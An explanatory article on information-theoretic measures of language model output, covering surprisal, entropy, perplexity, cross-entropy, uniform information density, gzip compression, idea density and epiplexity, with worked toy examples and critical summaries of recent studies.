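# Information-theoretic measures of information density in language model outputs

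## What do entropy, surprisal and information density mean for a text?

Information theory measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities open to its receiver. Claude Shannon set out the theory in 1948 as a general account of communication systems, and its measures apply to any process that produces symbols with definite probabilities. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assign a probability to every piece of text they write, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate the information in the text in bits. Researchers use these measurements to compare model-written text with human writing, and to look for signs that an answer is wrong or that a model is behaving abnormally. Entropy, surprisal, perplexity and information density are different quantities, though writers sometimes use the terms loosely.

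### Next-token prediction and surprisal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. For example, after the words "The capital of France is", a model with sufficient knowledge gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" (Katz, 2026, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*). To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

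Surprisal turns such a probability into an amount of information. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x | preceding text)

When the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. Some studies use the natural logarithm, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Katz notes that the word "surprisal" does not imply any feeling in the model.

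A toy language of four tokens, A, B, C and D, can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a model gives these tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, whatever came before. A real model computes a new distribution at each step. In the text ACB, the tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so their surprisals are 1, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 6 bits. The probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64, or 2^−6, which also gives a surprisal of 6 bits.

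Information density is the text's total surprisal divided by its length, here 6 bits over 3 tokens, or 2 bits per token. The value depends on the unit of length. If tokens A and C together spell one word and B spells another, the same text has word surprisals of 4 and 2 bits and a density of 3 bits per word. If the text is 12 characters long, its density is half a bit per character.

### Token entropy and perplexity

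Surprisal requires a token that has already appeared. Before the program picks one, there is only the distribution, and its entropy is the surprisal to expect from the next token:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the toy model, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With four tokens, the maximum is 2 bits.

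Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and not depend on whether a choice is made in one stage or two. The toy distribution illustrates the last requirement. The first stage decides between A and "not A" and has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time, a second stage decides between B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The total is 1 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.75 bits, as before. Shannon proved that only this formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit, but he justified it by its consequences for coding.

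A bit of surprisal can be understood as one binary digit in an efficient code. Suppose the toy model's tokens A, B, C and D are written as 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each code word has as many digits as its token has bits of surprisal, so ACB becomes 011010, which is six digits long, and a long text needs 1.75 digits per token on average. No reversible code can achieve a lower average. Shannon's theorem for noiseless channels states that a channel with a capacity of C bits per second can carry symbols from a source of entropy H at any average rate up to, but not above, C/H symbols per second. A channel of 7 bits per second could therefore carry four toy tokens per second.

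Perplexity expresses entropy as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36 for the toy model. For a text, the average surprisal replaces the entropy, so ACB, at 2 bits per token, has a perplexity of 4. Someone who always guesses A in the toy language is right half the time, so the inverse of the perplexity, 1/3.36 ≈ 0.30, is not the chance of a correct guess.

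Entropy is a property of a distribution, whereas surprisal depends on which tokens appear in the text. The toy model's entropy is 1.75 bits at each position whichever token follows, but the surprisal of its three-token texts ranges from 3 bits (AAA) to 9 bits (DDD), with an expected value of 5.25 bits. The two measures can differ greatly even at a single token. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, but the unlikely token has a surprisal of more than 6.6 bits.

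### Scoring a text with a different model

The model that measures a text can be different from the one that wrote it. Suppose a second model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and scores the same three tokens.

| Token | Probability, first model | Surprisal | Probability, second model | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
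| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Total | | 6 bits | | 8 bits |

Both models have a token entropy of 1.75 bits because their distributions contain the same four probabilities in a different order. But the total surprisal of the same text rises from 6 bits under the first model to 8 bits under the second, or from 2 to about 2.67 bits per token, and its perplexity rises from 4 to about 6.35.

Cross-entropy is the surprisal to expect when text from one source, with probabilities p, meets a scoring model with probabilities q:

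H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

In the example, the cross-entropy is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 1 = 2.25 bits per token. The 2.67 bits from ACB are an estimate of this value from a very short sample. Cross-entropy never falls below the entropy of the source. The excess, here half a bit per token, comes from scoring with the wrong probabilities.

The amount of information measured in a text depends on the model used to score it. Researchers have to use a scoring model for human writing because nobody has access to the probabilities in a writer's head. For model-written text, they could use the probabilities of the model that wrote it, but the available data often don't include them.

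### Long texts and the entropy of English

In real text each token depends on what came before, and the entropy rate takes this into account. It is the uncertainty that remains about the next unit when all the preceding units are known, in the limit of a very long text:

h = lim H(X_N | X_1, …, X_(N−1)) as N grows

Suppose the toy source now writes every token twice, as in AACCBB. The token frequencies don't change, so an entropy calculated from them alone is still 1.75 bits per token. But the second copy of each token adds no information, so the entropy rate is 0.875 bits per token. For sources with stable statistics, Shannon proved that the average surprisal of a long text, under the source's own probabilities, is almost certainly close to the entropy rate. The source's entropy can therefore be estimated from a text as long as a novel, but not from one of three tokens.

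Shannon applied these ideas to English and built imitations of it by hand. In one, he picked a word from a book, opened the book elsewhere, read until he found the same word, and copied the word that followed, then repeated the process with the new word. The result included "frontal attack on an English writer that the character of this point", which is locally plausible even though each word depends only on the one before it. This procedure is a simple language model, and modern models differ from it mainly in how much preceding text they use.

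Longer contexts make English more predictable, as Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), showed with figures for the information in each letter:

| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 26 letters | 4.70 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.14 |
| One preceding letter | 3.56 |
| Two preceding letters | 3.3 |
| Word frequencies | 2.62 |
| Structure over about eight letters | about 2.3 |
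| 100 preceding letters (space counted as a letter) | between 0.6 and 1.3 |

The last row could not come from frequency tables, so Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters (69%) correctly and made most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a variant, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. These numbers contain the same information as the passage, because an identical predictor could rebuild the passage from them.

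The frequencies of those numbers give bounds on the entropy. If q₁ is the share of letters guessed correctly on the first try, q₂ on the second and so on, the entropy lies between Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i and −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. An ideal guesser of the toy language would try A, B, C and D in that order, which gives a lower bound of 1.25 bits and an upper bound of 1.75 bits, equal to the true entropy. With 100 letters known, Shannon's subject guessed the next letter on the first try in 80 of 100 cases, and the estimate was about one bit per letter. On that estimate, English is roughly 75% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language fixes about three quarters of what the alphabet could carry.

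Shannon's estimate rests on only a hundred samples for each context length, and he had proved the lower bound only for ideal guessers, which people are not. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, objected that guess counts cannot converge on the true entropy except in degenerate cases, and had their subjects bet money on the next symbol at 27-for-1 odds instead. A bettor who stakes a fraction b of the capital on the symbol that comes up multiplies the capital by 27b, so the average of −log₂ b can be calculated from the growth of the capital. This is the average surprisal, with stakes in place of probabilities. Poorly chosen stakes slow this growth and make the entropy estimate too high, for the same reason that cross-entropy exceeds entropy. Scoring English with a language model works the same way, with the model's probabilities as the stakes.

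### Mutual information

Knowledge of one thing often reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information measures the average reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y once X is known. Suppose Y is the next token in the toy example and X is a hint that reveals only whether that token is A. Without the hint, the entropy is 1.75 bits. With it, the entropy is 0 in the half of cases where the token is A and 1.5 bits in the other half, which averages 0.75 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. Shannon proved that knowing X never increases the uncertainty about Y on average, and leaves it unchanged only when X and Y are independent. Mutual information is also symmetric, so knowing the token reduces the entropy of the hint by 1 bit.

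### Information without meaning

None of these formulas refers to what a text is about. Shannon wanted to reproduce at one point a message selected at another, and a system that does this must work for every message someone might send. He therefore treated the message as a selection from a set of possible ones. He accepted that messages often have meaning, but considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver concluded in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that, under Shannon's theory, a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain equal information. He added that the theory may still be relevant to meaning. How closely entropy tracks content in practice is an empirical question.

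### The uniform information density hypothesis

Linguists have applied Shannon's idea of a limited channel to conversation. Speech reaches a listener through noise, and the listener can process only so much information per second. Exceeding that limit causes misunderstandings, while staying far below it wastes time and effort. If the limit is constant, it is most efficient to convey information at a steady rate close to it. The uniform information density hypothesis therefore holds that when the grammar allows several ways of saying the same thing, speakers prefer the one that spreads the information most evenly. For example, including the optional "that" in "I thought (that) penguins could fly" spreads the information at the start of an unexpected clause over one more word.

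The argument assumes that peaks in surprisal add processing effort beyond their share of the total. A large body of reading research links the effort of processing a word to its surprisal, although Katz describes the matter as still under debate. If effort depended only on surprisal and were strictly proportional to it, smoothing would not reduce the total effort, because surprisals of 1, 3 and 2 bits would take as much effort as 2, 2 and 2. A capacity limit would make the peak harder to process, since the 3-bit token would overload a listener who can manage only 2 bits per token.

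Researchers usually measure uniformity by variance, in two versions. The global version averages the squared distance of each surprisal from the mean of the text, and the local version averages the squared jump from one unit to the next:

global = (1/n) Σ (sₜ − μ)²

local = (1/(n−1)) Σ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

Lower values mean a more even text. For ACB under the first model, the global value is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67 and the local value is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. In the order ABC, the surprisals would be 1, 2 and 3, so the global value would stay at 0.67 and the local value would fall to 1. The second model assigns more bits to ACB, but the text is also more even under that model (0.22 and 0.5). Density and uniformity are separate properties, and both depend on the scoring model.

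Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, cite evidence for the hypothesis at many levels of language, including dropped consonants, syllable length, abbreviated words and optional syntax. They also note that earlier comparisons found stronger support for global than for local uniformity, so the hypothesis describes a whole text better as a tendency to return to an average information rate than as a constant rate.

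In their own results, from texts in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese, surprisal falls towards the end of a sentence, paragraph or clause-like unit of discourse and jumps at the start of the next. In the German texts, the first token after a sentence boundary had on average more than six times the surprisal of the last token before it. When the team fitted regular waves to the surprisals, waves matched to the length of the clause-like units predicted them best in five of the six languages. The gain was modest. In English, the prediction error fell from 9.91 to 9.46, against a baseline that already included the position of boundaries. Tsipidi and colleagues present this as a refinement of the hypothesis. One explanation they offer, as speculation, is that the listener's capacity varies, shrinking towards the end of a unit as the listener has more material to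 integrate. If so, an efficient speaker should vary the rate of information too. The idea is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because telling an efficient fluctuation from an inefficient one would require an independent measure of capacity.

Part of the unevenness may come from the scoring model's lack of context. People usually speak about things they and their listeners can see or have already discussed, whereas most studies score sentences from text alone. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) tests this with models that process both images and text. Its first experiment scored 213,677 image captions in 30 languages, each with and without its picture. Including the picture significantly reduced both global and local variance in 27 languages, with the drop in global variance ranging from 12% in Finnish to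 54% in Japanese. Hebrew showed no significant change, local variance rose slightly in Arabic, and both measures rose in Telugu, which the researchers suspect may reflect weaknesses in the model or the way it splits words.

The second experiment used illustrated stories in 13 languages. In every language, surprisal was spread least evenly across a paragraph when the paragraph was scored alone. It was more even when the picture was included, more even still with the preceding text instead, and most even with both. The preceding text accounted for most of the increase in evenness. Both kinds of context lowered surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, where it peaks.

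These findings are weaker under a different measure of evenness. Variance falls when surprisals fall, even if their pattern stays the same. Halving every surprisal in a text, for example, cuts the variance to a quarter. The researchers therefore also divided the standard deviation by the mean, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. By this ratio, pictures made captions *less* even in all 30 languages. In "A polar bear is swimming", the picture lowered the surprisal of "polar" from 7.87 to 0.49 but left that of the opening "A" above 10, so "A" stood out against a much lower average. For the stories, pictures alone lowered the ratio or left it unchanged, but the preceding text raised it in 7 of the 13 languages, including English. The researchers consider raw variance the better guide to processing effort in short captions, but they have no data from human readers to confirm this.

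The design also does not test the hypothesis's central claim. Each text stayed the same while the scoring model received more or less context, so the results show how context affects the predictability of existing sentences. Testing whether speakers who share a picture with their listener choose the wording that spreads information more evenly would require an experiment with speakers.

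## How is the information density of a model's output measured?

Researchers who measure information density differ in what they count and which unit of length they divide by, so the term refers to several quantities. In papers from 2026 alone, it can mean the total surprisal of a caption, a property of a single reasoning step, or the number of propositions per ten words. The five main procedures also differ in the access they require.

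| Measure | What the researcher needs | Unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The writing model's probabilities, for the whole vocabulary or the most likely tokens | Token or reasoning step |
| Surprisal under a scoring model | The text and a model that returns token probabilities | Token, word or character |
| Compression ratio | The text | Byte of the original file |
| Entropy rate from counts | A large collection of text | Character or word |
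| Idea density | The text and a program that labels parts of speech | Word |

### Token entropy from the writing model

The most direct measure is the response's token entropy, which is the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, in bits per token. At each step of generation, a program records the probability of every token in the vocabulary and calculates the entropy of that distribution. Anyone with the model's weights can do this during generation, or afterward by running the same model over the text with the same prompt.

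Some researchers instead want a value for each step of a model's reasoning. One way to get this is to average the token entropies within the step. A response's overall average then depends on whether it is taken over tokens or steps. Suppose a response has one step of two tokens that average 3 bits and another of eight tokens that average 0.5 bits. The average is 1 bit over tokens but 1.75 bits over steps. *The Density of Thought* (2026) also measures the density of reasoning steps without using the model's probabilities, by repurposing Caveman Compression, a tool for shortening a model's input.

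### What the most likely tokens leave out

Companies that offer models through a programming interface often return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for only the most likely tokens. The maximum is 20 according to Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, who use such data to estimate how often a model answers correctly. They add up the terms of the entropy formula for the k tokens they can see and leave out the rest:

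H_k = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the k most likely tokens

The missing terms can add up to most of the entropy. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.931 and each of the next 19 has 0.001. These 20 tokens account for 95% of the probability and contribute about 0.29 bits. If the remaining 5% is spread evenly over 10,000 unseen tokens, each has a probability of 0.000005 and a surprisal of 17.6 bits. Together they contribute 0.05 × 17.6 ≈ 0.88 bits. The full entropy is about 1.17 bits, about four times the truncated value.

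The visible probabilities put limits on the missing amount. In this example, they leave a probability of r = 0.05 for the unseen tokens, none of which can be more likely than the last visible token, at 0.001. The unseen tokens therefore contribute at least r log₂(1/0.001), or about 0.50 bits. They contribute the most when the remainder is spread evenly over all M of them, which gives r log₂(M/r), or 0.88 bits for 10,000 unseen tokens and 1.05 bits for 100,000.

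In extreme cases, truncation can reverse which of two distributions appears more uncertain. If a model gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, its entropy is 15.6 bits, the maximum for that vocabulary. The terms for the top 20 tokens add up to 0.006 bits, so the distribution looks almost certain. A researcher can detect this by checking the total probability of the top 20 tokens, which is 0.0004 here.

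Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested whether truncation affected their results by recalculating the entropies of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using its full vocabulary on three sets of maths and physics problems. They compared how well the full and truncated values separated wrong answers from right ones, using the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one (0.5 is chance). For the mean, standard deviation, maximum and quantiles of a response's token entropies, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01, and typically by about 0.002. For skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution, it changed by up to 0.03, and the truncated values did slightly better.

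Truncating the entropy makes little practical difference when ranking one model's answers. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every response lost 0.88 bits per token. The test therefore doesn't show how many bits were missing or justify comparing two models' truncated entropies as if they were complete.

### Surprisal under a scoring model

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to calculate the surprisal of each token in 925 Reddit stories, given the preceding tokens. They added up the surprisals in each story and fitted a line to total surprisal against story length in tokens. The slope was 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, this is between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate for English.

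Perplexity can also be computed with a much simpler model, such as a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) used one with word counts from reference texts such as film subtitles and student essays, so a high perplexity means that a text contains word sequences that are rare in those sources. By "information density", they mean expressing the same content in fewer tokens, and perplexity is only an indirect sign of that.

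Researchers report a text's score in several equivalent forms. For the toy text ACB from the previous section, the average surprisal is 2 bits, the perplexity is 4, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/4. Each can be calculated from the others, so agreement between them is not additional evidence. Average surprisal and perplexity rank texts of any length in the same order, and the geometric mean ranks them in reverse.

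### Why cross-entropy is only an upper bound

The average surprisal under a scoring model estimates the cross-entropy, which exceeds the entropy of the source by:

H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

This sum cannot be negative, because ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y. Setting y = q(x)/p(x) and averaging with the source's probabilities gives Σ p(x) ln (q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0, and reversing the sign gives the result. The same argument applies at each position in a text, whatever came before. Zhong and colleagues' figure of 3.69 bits per token is therefore an estimate of an upper bound on the entropy rate of such stories. A better scoring model could lower the figure, but the calculation doesn't show by how much.

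Upper bounds can mislead a researcher who compares two sources. The toy source has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and its cross-entropy is 2.25 bits under the second toy model, which gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2. A source that writes all four tokens equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, but its cross-entropy under the same model is (2 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4, or 2.25 bits. The two sources get the same score although the second is less predictable.

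The bound applies to the average over a source's texts, so a single text can fall below it. For example, the toy source occasionally writes DDD, which has only 1 bit per token under the second model.

### A model's surprisal on its own long outputs

When the model that wrote a text also scores it, both distributions are the same and the excess disappears. Over a long output, the average surprisal then approaches the average token entropy, because token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token. The actual surprisal may be higher or lower at each step, but the difference is zero on average, whatever the text so far. Over many steps, these differences largely cancel out.

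In the toy language, the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of about 0.83 bits around the entropy of 1.75 bits. For an average over n tokens, the standard deviation is 0.83/√n, which is 0.48 bits for three tokens, 0.083 for 100 and 0.0083 for 10,000. A very short answer therefore gives only a rough estimate of the model's entropy, even when the probabilities are exact.

Nearly all long texts from a stable source have roughly the same probability per token, a result information theorists call the asymptotic equipartition property. A source with an entropy rate of h bits per token spreads almost all its probability over about 2^(nh) typical texts of n tokens. For a toy source with four possible tokens and an entropy rate of 1.75 bits per token, about 2^175 of the 2^200 possible 100-token texts are typical, or about one in 34 million.

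For the average surprisal to approach the entropy rate, the program has to draw tokens from the same distribution that it uses for scoring. If it always picked the most likely token, the toy model would write only A, and the average surprisal would be 1 bit. The source's statistics also have to be stable for every run to approach the same entropy rate. A language model may write a poem in one run and a list in another. Each run's average surprisal will approach that run's average token entropy, but the two runs can settle at different values.

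In *Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties to Generative AI*, Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll (2026) tested the property on Llama 3.1 and models from Google's Gemma family. They collected 583 outputs and extended some experiments beyond 15,000 tokens. In long texts, the average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy across different random seeds and sampling settings. Their report states the theorem without proving it, but the measurements agree with the argument above.

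Average surprisal and entropy often did not match when one model scored another's text. In 444 such comparisons, the cross-entropy averaged 4.13 bits per token and ranged from 0.65 to 8.35 bits. The average surprisal was often several standard deviations above the scoring model's entropy, even when both models belonged to the Gemma family. For *The Great Gatsby* and *Alice in Wonderland*, it was several standard deviations below, which Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll attribute to memorisation during training. Surprisal under another model is therefore a poor substitute for the entropy of the model that wrote the text.

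### Tokens, prompts and length

Models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens, which affects every value per token. Suppose one model splits a 12-character text into three tokens and another splits it into six, and both give the whole text a surprisal of 6 bits. The densities are 2 bits and 1 bit per token, and the perplexities are 4 and 2, but both densities are half a bit per character. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers should therefore divide the total surprisal by characters or bytes. The result is still slightly too high, because several token sequences can spell the same text and the usual calculation includes only one of them.

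The result also depends on whether the prompt is part of the context. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro include it, but researchers who score a finished text often have only the response. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris". With the question in the context, the answer might have a probability of 0.98 and a surprisal of 0.03 bits. Without the question, the probability might be 1 in 2,000 and the surprisal 11 bits. The lower figure measures what the answer adds to the question, while the higher one includes information the user had already supplied. If the probabilities are correct, the average difference over many prompts and responses is the mutual information between prompt and response.

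Differences in length also make density harder to interpret, especially when researchers use a total as a density. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (Yashwante and Yu, 2026) defines information density as the total surprisal of a caption under OpenAI's early model GPT-2, with no prompt. The captions describe series of numbers, such as measurements over time. Yashwante and Yu compared the original captions with shortened and expanded versions. The last column of this table shows the average total surprisal of each version divided by its average token count. The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm.

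| Caption version | Tokens | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 3.1 | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Two phrases | 14.0 | 69.5 | 5.0 |
| Four phrases | 37.2 | 149.1 | 4.0 |
| Original | 128.7 | 416.8 | 3.2 |
| Expanded | 312.3 | 867.4 | 2.8 |

The expanded captions are the densest by Yashwante and Yu's definition, which uses the total, but the least dense per token. The total is a reasonable measure of how much a caption expresses, and they report token counts beside it, but it doesn't measure information per unit of text. They found the same order under three sizes of GPT-2, which supports the ranking of the totals, although the captions differ so much in length that any other order would be surprising.

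Surprisal per token probably falls partly because the context grows. The first words of a text have little context to make them predictable, and they make up most of a three-token caption, so a short text can appear dense because of its length alone.

### Compression with gzip

A general-purpose file compressor such as gzip can be used without a language model or token probabilities. It replaces strings that occurred earlier in the file with short references and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means the text is more compressible. If a text of 1,000 one-byte characters shrinks to 450 bytes, the ratio is 0.45, or 3.6 bits per character.

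Since the compressed file is a reversible code, its average size is another upper bound on the entropy of the source, usually a loose one. gzip contains no statistics about English and detects only literal repetition. If the same 1,000 characters appear twice, the second copy adds very few bytes and the ratio falls to about 0.23. Replacing the second copy with a paraphrase would save much less space.

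Short texts compress badly because they contain few repeated strings. Each gzip file also has at least 18 bytes of header and checksum, which is 18% of the size of a 100-character text. To avoid these effects, *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compares human and model-written documents of similar length. The model-written documents became more compressible as they got longer, but the human ones did not, so the gap in compressibility at one length doesn't apply to all lengths.

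### Entropy rates from counts

Researchers can also estimate an entropy rate from a large collection of text, as Shannon did with letters, by counting how often each symbol follows each context of one symbol, then two, and so on. For each context length, they calculate the remaining uncertainty about the next symbol. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) applied this method to essays from 18 models, with contexts of up to six symbols, and fitted the curve a·e^(−bx) + c to the results, where x is the context length. As x grows, the first term approaches zero, so c is the estimated entropy rate.

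This method needs a large amount of text to estimate uncertainty accurately. In ACB, the only token that follows A is C, and the only token that follows C is B. Judging by these counts, each token determines the next, so the estimated uncertainty is 0 bits instead of 1.75. The same happens in large collections when most long sequences appear only once. Scharringhausen acknowledges this problem. An alphabet of 45 characters allows about 4 million sequences of four characters and 8.3 billion of six, while most of his samples contained between 3 and 27 million words.

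Two of Scharringhausen's estimates were negative, which is impossible for this kind of entropy. Both were for the highest temperature, at which the model chooses unlikely tokens most often. One sample contained only 140,000 words, but the other contained 10.6 million. The unit is also unclear, because he describes an alphabet of characters but reports bits per word. His figure for written American English is 0.716 bits per word, whereas Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter implies several bits per word. The figure would be more plausible per character. This uncertainty about the unit makes the paper's comparison of model and human text hard to interpret.

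A simpler calculation uses only the word frequencies within one text. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) treats the entropy of these frequencies as a measure of the text's richness. Shuffling the words does not change this value. Its maximum depends on the text's length. For a text of 100 words, the maximum is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

### Idea density and other counts of content

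Idea density is the number of propositions, or separate statements, per word, and does not involve probabilities. Trained coders can identify propositions by hand, but they must understand the text to follow the instructions. The program CPIDR approximates the hand count by labelling parts of speech. According to *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech* (2017), it counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions, then applies 37 rules to adjust the total.

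*Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* gives the example "The old man walked slowly down the dusty road", which contains five propositions: the man is old, he walked, he did so slowly, he went down the road, and the road is dusty. The article divides the five propositions by eight words, but the sentence has nine, so its idea density is 5/9 ≈ 0.56. This is a typical value. In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, two groups of speakers averaged 0.561 and 0.574, with standard deviations below 0.03. The paper found no relation between idea density and its own measure, "semantic density" (correlation 0.05).

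Small differences in method or material can matter within such a narrow range. *Propositional density* notes that scores vary with genre, so the scores of a story and a picture description are not directly comparable. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses idea density to judge whether statements are "informationally dense", but leaves out auxiliary verbs and reports propositions per ten words. Idea density also doesn't account for repetition. Writing the example sentence twice doubles both the propositions and the words, so the score remains 0.56, although the second copy is highly predictable and compresses well.

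Information density can also refer to other counts. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* uses the linguist Michael Halliday's lexical density, the number of lexical items per clause, and approximates it by dividing the total number of words by the number of verbs. The example sentence has nine words and one verb, so it scores 9.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) reported the number of extracted keywords per hundred words, but this density reflected little except response length. The number of keywords was close to its upper limit for all but the shortest responses. If the limit were 20, for example, a 100-word response would have 20 keywords per hundred words and a 200-word response would have 10, regardless of their content. The rank correlation between keyword density and length was about −1.0,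 and the researchers did not treat the density as independent evidence of quality.

How much a statement adds depends on what its audience has already read or heard. In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) therefore measure the information gain of each contribution to a discussion. Their program uses a language model to split each contribution into separate claims and compare them with the same speaker's earlier claims. It then adds a new claim to its record, updates an existing one or makes no change. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how much each contribution advanced the discussion in 80 segments from television debates and community meetings. The number of updated claims tracked these ratings more consistently than sentence entropy did.

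## Does a higher entropy mean more content or better writing?

A text with higher entropy is harder to predict. This may be because it has more content, but also because it is loosely worded or contains noise. Entropy and surprisal depend only on probabilities, so they can't distinguish these causes.

### Hard cases

Suppose a program draws 100 characters at random from the 26 letters and the space. Each character has a surprisal of log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so the string has about 475 bits. On Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, 100 characters of English have about 100 bits. A reader learns nothing from the random string, even though it has almost five times as much information as the English text.

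Repetition lowers the number of bits per token. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a total surprisal of 37 bits, or 3.7 bits per token, and a text contains it a hundred times. If the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99, each of these tokens has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits, and the 99 copies add only about 14 bits. The full text is a hundred times as long as the sentence, but its total surprisal is only 51 bits and its density is 0.05 bits per token. This matches the content well, since the copies add almost nothing new.

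A hundred paraphrases of a sentence add little content, but they have much higher surprisal than a hundred exact copies because the wording changes each time. If a model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 1/2 each, either word has 1 bit of surprisal, although the reader learns the same thing from both.

Surprisal also doesn't depend on truth. A model with no information about a coin toss can give "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails" the same probability, but only one of them is true. A false statement that many people repeat may have a lower surprisal than a true statement about an obscure subject.

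By Shannon's definition, a proof step that follows from its premises adds no information, because H(Y | X) = 0 whenever Y is a function of X. The product of 17 and 23, for example, can only be 391. Readers still often learn something from a proof, because they don't have unlimited time to work out every consequence themselves. Similarly, if a language model gives the answer 391 a probability of 1/8, the answer has a surprisal of 3 bits. These bits come from the model's limited ability to calculate, since the premises leave no uncertainty.

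### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory fails in such cases because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost no information.

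Another measure of the information in a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Under fair coin tosses, 0101010101 and 1001011100 both have a surprisal of 10 bits. Kolmogorov complexity reflects their difference in pattern, which is clearer in longer strings, but it is highest for random strings and doesn't limit the program's running time.

Finzi and colleagues instead consider the shortest description of the data that an observer with limited computing time could use. It has two parts: a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the data encoded with those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit, P* is the one that gives the shortest total description on average:

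P* = argmin ( |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] )

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the best program, which contains the regularities worth learning. The second term, calculated with P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

The following table applies the definition to sources of 1,000 binary digits. The program lengths are invented for illustration.

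| Source | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| A source with many learnable rules | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| A pseudorandom generator, limited time | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| The same generator, unlimited time | 150 | 100 | 250 |

For coin tosses, a longer program would not save any bits, so the best program is very short. For the source with many rules, the program is 280 bits longer but shortens the encoded data by 600 bits.

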